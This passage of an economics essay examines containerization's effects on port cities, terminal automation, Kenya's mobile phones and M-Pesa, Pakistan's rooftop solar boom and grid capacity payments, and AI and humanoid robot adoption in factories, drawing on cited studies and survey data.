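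Ducruet and colleagues applied a similar method to 553 port cities worldwide, using records of ship movements from 1950 to 1990. Cities with naturally deep water gained traffic from 1970 onwards but not in the 1950s, as one would expect if containers were the cause. They gained less if sea, wetland or steep slopes left little room to build. The extra traffic had no detectable effect on a city's population, though the margin of error allows for a rise or fall of about 10% if traffic doubled. Ducruet and colleagues suggest that noise, pollution and the loss of land cancelled out the benefits of better trade links.

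These findings don't necessarily contradict the American ones. Ducruet and colleagues had only 40 US cities in their sample, and Brooks and colleagues counted people up to 100 km from a port. A follow-up, *How Containerization Reshaped Global Trade* (Ducruet, Juhász and colleagues, 2025), concludes that nearby cities gained from ports even though the port cities did not.

The extra land that ports needed was a modest cost for the world as a whole. In Ducruet and colleagues' economic model, containers raised world welfare by 3.4%, while the extra land for ports cost 0.28% of world GDP. The model relies on many assumptions taken from other research, so these figures are less certain than the pattern of ship traffic.

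### Automating the container terminals

Container terminals are now established infrastructure themselves, and some of their owners are automating them. The first automated terminal opened in Rotterdam in the early 1990s. In *Desktop Research into Historic Automation Projects of Brownfield Container Terminals*, Burgos Gajardo, Taneja and van Koningsveld (2022) note that most later ones were also built on new sites, where automation had become normal by 2022. They identified 29 existing terminals that had converted to automation or were converting, and received answers from 12 of the operators.

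At 23 of the 29 terminals, the operator automated only the yard equipment that stacks containers. The other six also automated the vehicles that carry containers between the ship and the stacks. All six had spare capacity or were adding land, since the operator of a full terminal can't easily close a large part of it for testing.

Satellite images and the operators' answers show how the terminals kept working during the change. Sixteen converted one part of the yard at a time. Nine started on new land, so they partly bypassed the existing terminal instead of converting it. Sydney and Auckland tested automated machines on a small area and then switched over all at once, which closed the Sydney terminal for only three days. There is no information on the other two.

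Few operators reported how long the work took. Two needed about a year to install and test the equipment. After that stage, four took between 4 and 12 months to reach normal operation, and a pioneering terminal in Brisbane took 24. Burgos Gajardo and colleagues give no comparable times for new sites, so their evidence doesn't show whether building a new terminal is quicker than converting an existing one.

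The evidence on productivity is also mixed. Some operators reported faster handling, but two that automated their existing type of yard crane listed lower productivity as a drawback. Norfolk, in Virginia, doubled its capacity on the same 36 hectares, but it also changed the type of crane it used, so automation may not explain the whole increase. Yarımca, in Turkey, gained no capacity on its 26 hectares. The study cites an earlier finding that fully automated terminals handled containers more slowly than comparable terminals with human drivers.

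A new site doesn't guarantee a profit either. McKinsey estimated that to justify the investment, a new automated terminal would need either running costs 25% below those of a conventional one, or running costs 10% lower and productivity 30% higher. Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Container Terminal Automation* is more favourable, reporting that early adopters often gained more than they expected from fewer labour disputes and faster handling of trucks. Their savings on labour were only slightly larger than expected. Seven of the 12 operators who had converted a terminal said they did so partly to cut running costs, and most of those seven reported that they had cut them.

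## Mobile phones and rooftop solar: going round weak networks

Kenya had fewer than one fixed telephone line for every 100 people in 2000, and has never had as many as two. By 2024 it had 126 mobile subscriptions for every 100 people. This is a standard example of leapfrogging, in which people adopt a newer technology without first having the older one. In Pakistan, millions of households, farms and firms bought solar panels in the 2020s because grid electricity was expensive and unreliable. But Pakistan already had a national grid and more power plants than it needed, and somebody still has to pay for both.

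### Telephones with and without lines

The table shows subscriptions per 100 people. The mobile figures come from FRED's *Mobile Cellular Subscriptions in Kenya*, *Mobile Cellular Subscriptions in India* and *Mobile Cellular Subscriptions in Germany*, and the fixed-line figures come from IndexMundi's *Kenya*. All of them originally come from data that governments report to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency.

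| Year | Kenya, fixed | Kenya, mobile | India, mobile | Germany, mobile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 5 |
| 2000 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 59 |
| 2005 | 0.8 | 13 | 8 | 97 |
| 2010 | 0.9 | 60 | 60 | 109 |
| 2015 | 0.2 | 80 | 75 | 117 |
| 2020 | 0.1 | 118 | 82 | 128 |
| 2024 | – | 126 | 79 | 129 |

India never had more than about five fixed lines per 100 people. Germany had 66.8 at its peak in 2005, according to CEIC's *Germany Teledensity*.

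Having no old network to replace doesn't seem to have made mobile phones spread faster. They went from 10 to 60 subscriptions per 100 people in about three years in Germany, just under five in India and five and a half in Kenya, even though countries that adopt a technology later usually do so faster. Germans were much richer, which may hide some advantage of starting without lines. The difference in speed was much larger between Kenya's mobile phones and its fixed lines, which rose from 0.3 to just under 1 per 100 people between 1965 and 2002. Mobile phones added more than that increase in 2001 alone.

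The existing fixed network mattered more to what happened after mobile phones spread. Kenya's fixed subscriptions fell by 90% between 2009 and 2020. Germany still had 46.3 per 100 people in 2022, according to PaintMaps' *Fixed telephone subscriptions (per 100 people) (World)*, about 30% below its peak. Across the rich countries of the OECD, IndexMundi's *OECD members* shows a fall from 599 million fixed lines in 2001 to 448 million in 2020. A line already in the ground costs little to keep, and many households also use it for the internet, so most of these lines stayed in use after people switched to mobile calls.

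These figures count subscriptions, and some people have several. Jack and Suri's *Mobile Money* (2011) notes that some Kenyans own two or more phones to take advantage of different companies' prices. The fixed-line figures are also uncertain. *Mobile Money* puts Kenya's landlines at around 250,000 in 2008, while the ITU series has about 646,000. Our World in Data's *Landline phone subscriptions* (2026) explains that the ITU also counts fixed wireless connections. This probably accounts for most of the gap.

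### One tower or thousands of wires

A telephone company that wires a home pays for a line that only one household will use. If the household makes few calls or stops paying, the company can't move the line. A mobile tower serves everyone within range, and customers buy their own handsets.

A mobile tower is cheaper than wiring each home once it has more than *T*/*w* subscribers, where *T* is the cost of the tower and *w* is the cost of wiring one home. If a tower costs $200,000 and a line costs $1,000 (round numbers chosen for illustration), the two cost the same at 200 subscribers. At 2,000 subscribers, the tower costs $100 per subscriber. Wires cost more where homes are far apart, so a tower's advantage is often larger in the countryside, as long as enough people live within its range.

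Safaricom, Kenya's largest mobile company, had 1,923 towers in 2009, or one for about 17,650 people. A wired network with one line for every five people would have needed around 3,500 lines to serve that many people. This comparison somewhat overstates the towers' advantage, because not everyone near a tower was a Safaricom customer and other companies had towers too.

A tower can handle only so many calls at once, so busy places need more of them. By Jack and Suri's figures, Nairobi had 30% of Safaricom's towers but about 8% of the population. Western province had one tower for every 46,000 people, and the dry north-east had one for every 1,089 square miles. Companies built first and most densely where they had the most customers, much as they would have with a wired network, but they could reach far more people before another tower stopped being worth the cost.

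### What mobile phones still needed

A mobile phone tower replaces only the last stretch of a telephone network. Calls between towers travel over microwave links or cables, and Kenya's first undersea fibre cables arrived only in 2009. Towers need electricity day and night, so in places without a grid they often ran on diesel generators. People with no power at home had to charge their phones elsewhere. Like AT&T's early rivals, mobile companies also needed a connection to the existing telephone network.

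Companies that use the same radio frequencies in the same place interfere with each other, so a government has to license the spectrum. Kenya's first mobile companies were publicly owned and ran only small operations in the 1990s. The country had mobile phones from 1992 but lacked the conditions for them to spread, and it had fewer than one subscription per 1,000 people until 2000.

Prepaid billing was one of those conditions. A company that bills its customers monthly needs to know where they live and whether they will pay, and in 2006 fewer than one in five Kenyan adults used a bank account or insurance product. With prepaid airtime, customers pay first and can buy small amounts when they have the money.

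Wired connections are now growing again, this time for data. Kenya's fibre subscriptions rose from 268,753 in 2019 to over a million in 2024, according to Wanyoike's *Fixed fibre optic data subscriptions in Kenya* (2025). The country never had that many fixed telephone subscriptions. Worldwide, fixed broadband has reached 20 subscriptions per 100 people, according to ITU's *5G subscriptions already represent more than one-third of all mobile broadband subscriptions* (2025), while fixed telephones peaked at 19 in 2006. Kenya skipped copper telephone lines, but it may have only postponed much of the work of wiring homes.

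African countries did not leapfrog in every technology. Jack and Suri note that mobile phones spread rapidly, while adoption of improved seed and fertiliser had been "frustratingly weak". Neither seed nor fertiliser needs a national network, so the lack of an incumbent is not enough to make a technology spread.

### M-Pesa: a bypass built on a bypass

Kenyans were sending money by phone before any company offered it as a service. They bought prepaid airtime and sent it to a relative, who sold it to a local broker for cash. Safaricom turned this into a formal service, M-Pesa, in March 2007. A customer gives cash to an agent, who credits the customer's phone account with electronic money. The customer can send this money by text message, and the recipient can exchange it for cash at another agent.

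M-Pesa, a mobile money service, reached about 65% of Kenyan households by the end of 2009. *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money* found that by 2016, 96% of households had at least one mobile money user. Kenya had 110,000 agents and only 2,700 cash machines. Building bank branches on that scale would have taken far more money and time than recruiting agents, who needed little besides a phone, some cash and a place to keep it.

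But M-Pesa still depended on banks, even though it bypassed their branches. Safaricom put customers' cash in trust accounts at commercial banks, and every agent needed a bank account. About 65% of the households using M-Pesa in 2009 already had at least one bank account. In the year to September 2008, banks transferred nearly 700 times as much money among themselves as passed through M-Pesa. The service replaced sending cash in envelopes and other ways of making small payments much more than it replaced banking.

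A good mobile network didn't guarantee this result, as similar services in Tanzania and South Africa had reached far fewer people at the time. Safaricom's nearly 80% share of Kenya's mobile market may have helped, because most people a customer wanted to pay were already on the same network.

M-Pesa also seems to have helped households cope with setbacks. Jack and Suri (2014), *Risk Sharing and Transactions Costs*, found that an unexpected setback reduced consumption by 7% in households without M-Pesa but had no effect on consumption in households with it. Users could get help from more people, and faster.

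To study longer-term effects, Suri and Jack compared households that gained many nearby agents between 2008 and 2010 with households in the same area that gained few. This is better than comparing users with non-users, who might differ in income or ambition. By 2014, each additional agent within 1 km was associated with a 0.7 percentage point lower chance of living in extreme poverty. Extrapolating to the whole country, they estimated that M-Pesa had lifted 194,000 households, or 2% of the total, out of extreme poverty and moved 185,000 women into business or retail as their main occupation.

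The survey lost 35% of its households outside Nairobi over six years, and Suri and Jack dropped Nairobi after 2011. In *Is fin-tech the new panacea for poverty alleviation and local development?*, Bateman, Duvendack and Loubere also dispute the study's conclusions. One of their objections, as summarized in Phenomenal World's *Eye Machine*, is that the study ignores how many of the new small businesses closed. This objection weakens the finding about women's occupations more than the one about poverty, because a family whose business had failed would presumably report lower consumption if it was still in the survey. Households did adopt M-Pesa very quickly, whatever its effect on their incomes.

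### How Pakistan bought its panels

Pakistan imported about 7.6 GW of solar panels in 2023, 16.4 GW in 2024 and 16.9 GW in 2025, according to The Friday Times' *Pakistan's Solar Boom Is Moving Faster Than Its Power Grid* (2026). Geo News' *Pakistan becomes world's third-largest importer of solar panels* (2026) cites a government report that puts the 2024 figure at 17 GW. Forecasts made during 2024 had gone as high as 22 GW (World Economic Forum, 2024). Growth has since stopped. Imports in December 2025 were worth only $11.8 million, the lowest monthly figure in about four years (Business Recorder). In the first seven months of 2026, 7.2 GW arrived, a rate of about 12 GW a year.

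Price explains most of the boom. In mid-2026, grid electricity cost many customers about Rs40 per kilowatt-hour, while a home solar system with a medium-sized battery could supply it for about Rs20, according to *The solarisation of Pakistan's energy economy* (Jones, Imran and colleagues, 2026). Power from a diesel generator cost about Rs120. Electricity bills had risen by 155% since 2021, according to Renewables First's *Chinese solar panel imports to Pakistan are soaring this year* (2025), and rolling blackouts gave people another reason to buy.

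Most of the panels are distributed solar, which customers own and use on site. The table shows how its output grew between the financial years ending in June 2023 and June 2025, using figures from Jones and colleagues.

| Users | Solar output, 2023 (TWh) | Solar output, 2025 (TWh) | Change in grid electricity use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes | 7 | 23 | +6% |
| Industry | 4 | 13 | −6% |
| Farms | 3 | 11 | −38% |
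| Shops and offices | 1 | 4 | +8% |

Distributed solar rose from 10% to 28% of Pakistan's electricity generation in those two years. A Fisher-Pry curve through these shares gives a takeover time of seven years if solar could eventually supply all of the country's electricity, or between five and six years if its ceiling is 50% because panels don't generate at night. Both are faster than most of the substitutions in Fisher and Pry's list, but they depend on only two data points, taken during the steepest part of the boom.

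Nobody has counted the panels directly. China had exported 47 GW of them to Pakistan by June 2025, and Renewables First, a think tank in Islamabad, estimates that 38 GW were in use. Satellite images gave an estimate of 27.5 GW, and a survey of 5,300 homes and businesses gave 33 GW. Using the lowest estimate would reduce solar's share from 28% to about 22%. Jones and colleagues work for Ember and Renewables First, which both favour clean energy, but the change was very fast even by the lowest estimate.

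Buyers could move this quickly because solar panels take almost no time to install. They installed 27 GW in two years, while the 525 MW Nandipur gas plant took eight years from government approval to commercial operation and the 660 MW Jamshoro coal plant took 12. Jones and colleagues point out that 27 GW equals the capacity of all the coal, gas and oil plants operating in Pakistan, but this comparison overstates solar's contribution. At the average output they assume, 27 GW of panels generate about as much electricity as 6 GW of power plants running three-quarters of the time.

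Solar output grew by 36 TWh, but grid generation fell by only about 3%, because much of the new electricity ran fans, air conditioners and pumps that people would not have run at grid prices, or replaced diesel and gas. Solar replaced diesel most clearly on farms, where the share of wells with diesel pumps fell from 79% in 2022 to 28% in 2025, while the share with solar pumps rose from almost nothing to 61%. The number of wells also grew by 16%, which adds to the risk that farmers will exhaust the groundwater.

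### Paying for power plants that stand idle

Pakistan had signed long-term contracts under which it must pay power companies for keeping plants available, even if nobody uses their electricity. These capacity payments made up 61% of what the country paid for power in the year to June 2025, or about Rs1.8 trillion ($6.5 billion), according to Profit's *61% of Pakistan's Rs2.94 trillion power bill* (2026). They averaged Rs14.3 a unit, compared with Rs9.0 for fuel and the other costs of generating the electricity. The country had 41,212 MW of capacity and a peak demand of just over 33,000 MW, according to The News's *Power sector mired in inefficiency*.

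Salter's rule assumes that a plant's owner bears the loss when the price falls. Pakistan's contracts largely protect owners from this loss, so it falls on customers and the government. Economists call the obligations under such contracts stranded costs when sales no longer cover them.

The feedback is easy to write down. Let *F* be the yearly capacity payments, *v* the cost of producing one more unit, and *Q* the number of units sold. To recover its costs, the system has to charge an average of

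*P* = *v* + *F*/*Q*

*CTBCM Sandbox*, a paper by the Islamabad think tank SDPI, uses 2026 forecasts of Rs1,777 billion for *F*, Rs9.12 for *v* and 101.23 billion units for *Q*. These give a price of about Rs26.7 per unit. If sales fall by 10%, *F* stays the same and the price rises to about Rs28.6. The higher price gives more customers a reason to buy solar panels, which reduces sales further.

How far this goes depends on how strongly customers respond. Suppose each 1% rise in the price makes them buy ε% less from the grid. Fixed costs make up a share *s* of the price, about 66% here, so a small initial loss of sales eventually grows by a factor of

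1 / (1 − ε*s*)

If ε is 0.5, an initial loss of 1% ends up as about 1.5%. The loss grows without limit only if ε is greater than about 1.5. Pakistan could therefore have a serious and worsening problem without the often predicted "death spiral". But cheaper batteries would raise ε, because customers could replace more of the grid power they buy. This calculation leaves out the companies' own distribution costs and some smaller charges, but the cost of buying power makes up over 85% of the tariff, according to the electricity regulator, NEPRA (2026).

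Solar is not the main reason tariffs became so high. At least up to mid-2025, high tariffs did more to cause the solar boom than the boom did to raise tariffs. A 3% fall in grid output raises the capacity charge by only about Rs0.4 a unit. Even if the grid had supplied all 36 TWh of the additional solar output, the charge would have been only about Rs3 lower, and people would not have bought that much at grid prices.

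The average may understate the damage, because the customers who leave tend to be those who bring the grid more revenue. Heavy household users and businesses pay up to 18 US cents a unit, according to the Payne Institute's *Pakistan's Solar Surge*, while rooftop solar costs about 5, so they have the most to gain from panels. About 18% of households owned panels by 2025, mostly those with higher incomes. People who can't afford panels must pay a larger share of the grid's costs.

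### The government's response

Pakistan ended contracts for about 2,829 MW of unused capacity, which NEPRA expects to save over Rs900 billion over time, according to Geo News' *Discos' performance piles Rs397bn onto circular debt in FY24-25*. This reduces *F* directly. It has not solved the problem, since NEPRA still forecast Rs1,923 billion in capacity payments for 2026, as Geo News reports in *Consumers to bear Rs2.95tr burden amid power sector's deepening financial strain*. (That total evidently covers more of the system than SDPI's figure.)

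The government has also made exporting solar power less attractive. Under net metering, each unit a customer sent to the grid cancelled out one they bought, so it was worth the full retail price. Pakistan Tribune's *Net Billing vs Net Metering in Pakistan* (2026) explains that new customers have been on net billing since 9 February 2026. They pay the normal tariff for what they buy but receive a lower price, based on the average cost of energy, for what they export. If that price is about Rs9 a unit, someone who buys at Rs40 has to export more than four units to pay for one. By December, Lahore's electricity company was moving its solar users to the new system, according to Daily Pakistan's *Blow to Electricity Consumers as LESCO moves Solar Users From Net Metering* (2026).

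Net billing removes a subsidy that other customers helped pay for, but most solar owners never used that subsidy. *Pakistan's Solar Boom Reaches 7,000 MW* (Bilal, 2026) puts registered rooftop capacity at almost 7 GW in June 2026, a small part of the total. The other owners save money by using their own power and buying less, and the new rules don't affect those savings.

The change also makes batteries more attractive, because customers can use stored electricity in the evening instead of buying it at full price. pv magazine's *Pakistan imports 4.6 GWh of BESS in 2025* (2026) reports that battery imports rose from 1.4 GWh in 2024 to 4.6 GWh in 2025. The Express Tribune's *Battery storage imports cross 4.5GW in H1* (2026) suggests that imports in the first half of 2026 may have matched the 2025 total, if its headline means gigawatt-hours. The policy was meant to bring demand back to the grid,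 but it may lead some customers to rely on the grid even less.

### After dark

For now, most solar users still need the grid. All the lithium-ion batteries that Pakistan imported from 2018 to 2025 could hold 7.6 GWh, about 5% of the roughly 140 GWh that distributed solar produced on an average day in the year to June 2025. Enough storage for a 24-hour supply costs more than the panels, and many households can't afford it.

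Solar panels have largely ended daytime power cuts, but they have moved the grid's peak to the evening. When the closure of the Strait of Hormuz caused a fuel shortage in 2026, the government brought back evening cuts, while solar met much of the daytime demand. To meet the evening peak, the grid needs nearly as much capacity as before, even though its customers buy less from it. NEPRA's *State of the Industry Report 2025* (2025) puts average monthly peak demand at 27,588 MW in the year to June 2023 and 27,102 MW two years later, a fall of less than 2%.

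A tariff that charged more for the connection and less for each unit would match these costs better. It would also reduce the saving from solar and give anyone with a large enough battery a reason to disconnect completely.

Off-grid systems have so far been a minority. The Payne Institute cites estimates of 8.3 GW off the grid in 2025, against about 24 GW owned by customers still connected to it. About 80% of solar capacity on farms was off-grid, since a pump can run when the sun is out and stop at night. A factory that runs around the clock needs power at night too, and heavy industry needs more power than its roof can supply. Even where distributed solar has spread fastest, it has reduced but not eliminated the need for new transmission lines.

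### Filling a gap and taking customers

A mobile phone did nearly everything a fixed telephone did and was also portable, so Kenyans who bought one had no reason to keep a landline as a backup. Solar panels without batteries can replace only part of what the grid provides, so their owners usually want a grid connection too. Solar therefore bypasses the grid less completely than mobile phones bypassed landlines, even though its share of Pakistan's electricity grew from a tenth to more than a quarter in two years.

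The size of the old network also determined who lost. Kenya never had as many as 700,000 fixed-line subscriptions, so even a 90% fall left little investment unused. Pakistan, by contrast, owes its power plants more than $6 billion a year, whether or not anyone buys their electricity. Solar helped people who had never had a reliable supply, much as mobile phones helped Kenyans. But when existing customers buy less electricity from the grid, other customers have to pay more of that bill.

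In both countries, customers bought the new technology in small units with their own money, and the owners of the old networks could do little to stop them. Kenya's phone companies still had to get licences and build towers, while a Pakistani household could install rooftop panels without anyone planning a power station. The electricity companies could change what they paid for power exported to the grid, but they had little control over the solar power that households used themselves.

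## AI and robots in existing and new factories

At the start of November 2026, 25% of US employers had used AI somewhere in their business in the previous two weeks, according to Census Bureau figures in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. That includes any firm that asked a chatbot to draft one advertisement. The share of industrial production that depends on AI is much smaller, and hardly anyone measures it. Manufacturers are trying new production lines that need few people, as well as retrofits such as humanoid robots in existing car plants.

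### People, firms and production

Individuals can adopt AI faster than firms, because an employee can start using a chatbot before the employer reorganises anything. The Federal Reserve (2026) estimates that 41% of the US labour force uses generative AI, while 18% of firms use any AI. Much of this use is light. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. More than two-thirds used AI regularly, but their use averaged only 1.5 hours a week.

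The same executives reported that 69% of their firms used AI, far above the Census Bureau's figure. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, explains why such estimates differ. In a McKinsey survey, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisations regularly used AI, but 36% of respondents worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion. The payments company Ramp found that 55.9% of the US businesses in its data paid for an AI product in September 2026. The Census Bureau draws its sample from 1.2 million businesses, many of them tiny. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, or 32% when larger employers are given more weight.

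The Bureau has also changed its question twice. Until November 2025, it asked whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services". According to Goldschlag, an economist at the Economic Innovation Group, the share answering yes rose from 4.6% at the beginning of 2024 to 10% in September 2025. The Bureau then began asking about "any of its business functions", and the share jumped to 17.3%. Willison (2026) reports in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in October 2026 to comply with an executive order. That change has had no obvious effect so far, since the share was 24.6% just before it and 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two surveys.

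Between the two changes, the share of employers using AI rose from 17.3% to 24.6% in less than 11 months. If all employers eventually use AI, a Fisher-Pry curve through those figures gives a takeover time of about nine years and reaches half of employers around the end of 2028. But this is how fast firms start using AI for any purpose. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 57% of the firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions, most often sales. About two-thirds used it mainly to help people with their tasks, and only 2% had cut jobs.

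Manufacturing is behind the average in AI use, and the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* places it in the lower half of US sectors. *AI Adoption in US Manufacturing Has Quadrupled Since 2023* (Kronenberg, 2026) gives two figures for the share of manufacturers using AI in early 2026, 12.6% and 13.9%. Kronenberg works for a company that sells software to manufacturers, but the data come from the Census Bureau. The reported growth since 2023 is unreliable because it combines answers to two different questions. In late 2025, manufacturers expected their rate of use to rise by five or six percentage points within six months. Firms' expectations in this survey have usually been about right, and the Minneapolis Fed's *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* (2026) also concludes that firms are probably following through on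 their plans.

The OECD describes AI use in European manufacturing as modest and fragmented, with drug and electronics makers ahead of producers of food, textiles and basic metals. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* covers all sectors and reports that the most common use was analysing written language, which is mostly office work.

Chinese figures are harder to compare. Ma and Wang (2026), in *上半年制造业人工智能重点场景应用普及率超34%* ("AI in over 34% of key manufacturing scenarios in the first half of the year"), report a state research centre's finding that AI's penetration of key manufacturing scenarios was 34.2%, up 5.5 percentage points on the year before. A scenario is presumably a use such as quality inspection, so the figure isn't a share of output or of firms. Only about a tenth of the larger manufacturers used large AI models.

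The best American data on the share of production that relies on AI are from 2021. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a compulsory Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 plants. The table shows its results alongside the more recent figures.

| Who | What counts as using AI | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US employers | Producing goods or services | September 2025 | 10% |
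| US employers | Any business function | November 2026 | 25% |
| US manufacturers | Any business function | February 2026 | 13–14% |
| Large US manufacturers | Any business function | February 2026 | 29% |
| EU firms with at least 10 employees | Any AI technology | 2025 | 20% |
| Larger Chinese manufacturers | Large AI models | First half of 2026 | 11% |
| US manufacturing plants | Any AI | 2021 | 23% |
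| US manufacturing plants | Any AI, weighted by how much they relied on it | 2021 | 8% |

AI use in American manufacturing almost certainly didn't fall between 2021 and 2026. The 2021 survey counted plants, many of which belong to large firms, while the newer one counts firms. The 2021 survey also asked about particular functions and machines, such as vision systems and automated guided vehicles, which a manager might forget when answering the newer survey's single general question. With a narrower list of technologies, the 2021 figures are 13% of plants and an intensity of 2.3%. Nobody has published a comparable measure of intensity since, so it is unclear how much more of US production depends on AI now.

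### The J-curve

When a factory adopts a new technology, its productivity can fall before rising above its starting level, a pattern economists call a J-curve. Productivity drops at first because engineers spend time redesigning the work, employees have to learn new methods, and the old routines may stop working before the new ones are reliable.

Part of such a dip can be an accounting artefact. If engineers spend a month developing a system that will be useful for years, their wages count as an input, but statisticians may not count the system as output. The dip is real if the line stops more often or makes more defective parts.

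The size and length of the dip determine how long a firm must wait to come out ahead. Suppose productivity falls by *a* for *T* years and is then higher than it was originally by *b*. Ignoring interest, the gains have made up for the losses after

*T* + *aT*/*b*

years. A loss of 4% for two years followed by a gain of 2% takes six years to pay off, while a later gain of 8% would reduce the wait to three. A firm that was barely profitable at the start may not last that long.

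### AI in American plants

McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, looked for this pattern in two sets of Census Bureau records. One was the 2021 survey, in which the average plant had about 170 employees and was 29 years old. The other followed about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017, with growth records up to 2021. Both predate ChatGPT, so the AI they cover is mostly older technology that makes predictions or recognises images and speech.

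They gave each plant a score based on its answers about AI in six functions, including quality control, maintenance and sales forecasting, and about specific technologies such as machine vision. They estimated how productivity changes when this score rises by one standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary. The table shows their main estimates, in which productivity means output relative to labour, capital and other inputs.

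| Comparison | Productivity effect of one standard deviation more AI |
|---|---|
| Similar plants in 2021 | −1.3% |
| The same firms in 2012 and 2017 | About −2% |
| Plants whose use of AI depended on having the skills for it, 2021 | −44% |
| The same method, plants at least 25 years old | −68% |

The first estimate compares plants of similar size, industry, management, equipment and use of other digital tools. Without these adjustments, plants that used more AI looked better than the rest. The second follows individual firms over time, which removes permanent differences between them, and assumes that almost none used AI in 2012. A firm might still have adopted AI because it was already in trouble.

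The much larger estimates come from a method called instrumental variables. McElheran and colleagues compared plants whose managers named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier with those whose managers didn't. Plants without this barrier used about 8% more AI. If AI expertise affects productivity only by making a plant more likely to use AI, any difference in productivity between the groups must come from AI. The method then scales up that difference to estimate the effect of a much larger increase in AI use.

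This scaling makes the result sensitive to small errors in the assumption. Managers who had never thought about AI might also not have named expertise as a barrier, and their plants could differ in other ways. McElheran and colleagues checked two groups in which naming this barrier made no difference to AI use: plants making one-off orders and firms with a single plant. Productivity in these groups didn't differ noticeably between those that named the barrier and those that didn't, which supports the assumption.

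Even if the 44% is right, it applies only to plants on the margin of adopting AI, about 3% of the sample, so the smaller estimates are a better guide to the typical adopter. The marginal plants usually belonged to larger firms but had digitized relatively little of their information. Their estimated loss was about $11 million a year, as much as the average plant's entire profit. An earlier version, *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), called the evidence for the J-curve "causal", but the December draft is more cautious.

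Other changes suggest that the losses weren't just an accounting artefact. Plants that adopted AI held more half-finished goods, bought more industrial robots and employed fewer people in the short run. Half-finished goods pile up when the stages of production no longer run at the same pace, or when managers want a buffer against breakdowns.

The recovery came between 2017 and 2021, when firms that were using AI in 2017 and survived until 2021 grew faster than other firms in sales, employment and output per worker. Greater AI use was associated with employment growth of about 0.8%, while employment in manufacturing as a whole fell by 1.5%. These comparisons leave out firms that closed, some possibly because of the dip. Faster growth also doesn't prove that a firm came out ahead, since a firm that loses 2% and then grows 2% more than its rivals has only made up its loss. McElheran and colleagues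 don't know the year each firm adopted AI, so they can't say how long the losses lasted.

### Older and younger firms

Older plants and firms accounted for most of the losses. Among younger plants, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with about 2% higher growth in output per worker from 2017 to 2021. When the analysis of firms allowed the effect of AI to vary with age, AI use was associated with higher productivity in the youngest firms even in the early period.

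McElheran and colleagues trace some of the difference to management. Many older plants relied on routines in which shop-floor employees knew the production targets and regularly reviewed how the line was performing. When these plants adopted AI, they dropped many of those routines and so lost a way of learning from the people who ran the machines. McElheran and colleagues attribute roughly half of the older plants' loss to this change, because it accounts for a loss of about 32%, compared with a total of 68%. But percentage losses this large can't simply be added together, and on the logarithmic scale of the original estimates the share is closer to a third. McElheran told MIT Sloan that AI "isn't plug-and-play" and that established firms in particular face friction when they change their systems around it.

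This is some of the best evidence that retrofitting AI causes losses, which resemble the slow gains from putting electric motors into steam-powered factories. But it doesn't measure the benefit of bypassing existing factories, because most of the younger plants had also opened before they adopted AI. Their advantage was having fewer old routines to disrupt, and perhaps more ambitious plans, since firms trying to enter new markets also lost less.

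When one plant in a firm used AI, output per worker seemed to be about 40% higher at the firm's plants that didn't use it. That estimate comes from the same method as the 44% loss and is probably just as fragile. If the effect is real, a large incumbent could offset losses at one plant with gains at others, which a new company with a single plant can't do.

More recent surveys show neither a large loss nor a large gain from AI. Nine in ten executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey said AI had had no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. In China, Caixin's *AI投入扩大，正反馈却在下降* (2026) ("AI spending grows, but positive feedback falls") found that industrial firms were slowly increasing their spending on AI but were less positive about the results. This could be the dip of a J-curve, or firms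 could be finding that some uses of AI aren't worth the money.

Cost is also the most common reason for delay. In the 2021 survey, 43% of plant managers named it as a barrier and 28% had trouble identifying a use for AI. Only about 1% mentioned uncertainty about regulations or standards. AI has since become far cheaper and more capable, which should reduce both of the main barriers, but managers were presumably counting the cost of disruption as well as software.

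### Humanoids in BMW's plants

Factories have had industrial robots since 1961, but only 12% of US manufacturing plants used any in 2021, as Goldschlag notes. Even among makers of cars and other transport equipment, only 31% did. Engineers usually have to design a workstation around a conventional robot arm, program it for each task and keep people out of its way. The expense is worthwhile for a weld that the arm will repeat a million times, but less so for a task that changes every few weeks. Makers of humanoid robots hope to sell machines that can do the remaining tasks at existing workstations.

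BMW is one of the main test cases. eWeek's *BMW’s Humanoid Robot Push Tests the IT Backbone Behind Factory AI* (2026) reports that in mid-2026 the company was expanding its humanoid robot trials at Spartanburg and at Leipzig, in Germany. A robot called Figure 03 was handling components in production logistics, which means getting parts to where the line needs them.

Figure, the Californian company that makes this robot, published results from an earlier trial at Spartanburg in November 2025. Its previous model had placed sheet-metal parts in a fixture for conventional robots to weld. Figure said its robots had run for more than 1,250 hours, loaded more than 90,000 parts and contributed to more than 30,000 cars. A full-time employee works 1,250 hours in seven or eight months. The target was to load three parts in each 84-second cycle. The totals work out at about 150 seconds of running time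 for every three parts, so the robots either missed the target for much of the trial or spent a lot of time waiting. These are the company's own figures, and they don't include the engineers' time, which is needed to compare the robots' cost with a human worker's.

According to eWeek, BMW's trials show how much factory AI depends on data, interfaces, governance and the design of a plant's computer systems. A person who finds an empty parts rack can ask a colleague what to do. A robot needs a connection to the system that tracks the parts, and someone has to decide what the robot may do when the system's records don't match what is in the rack. Volvo faces the same problem in Ghent.

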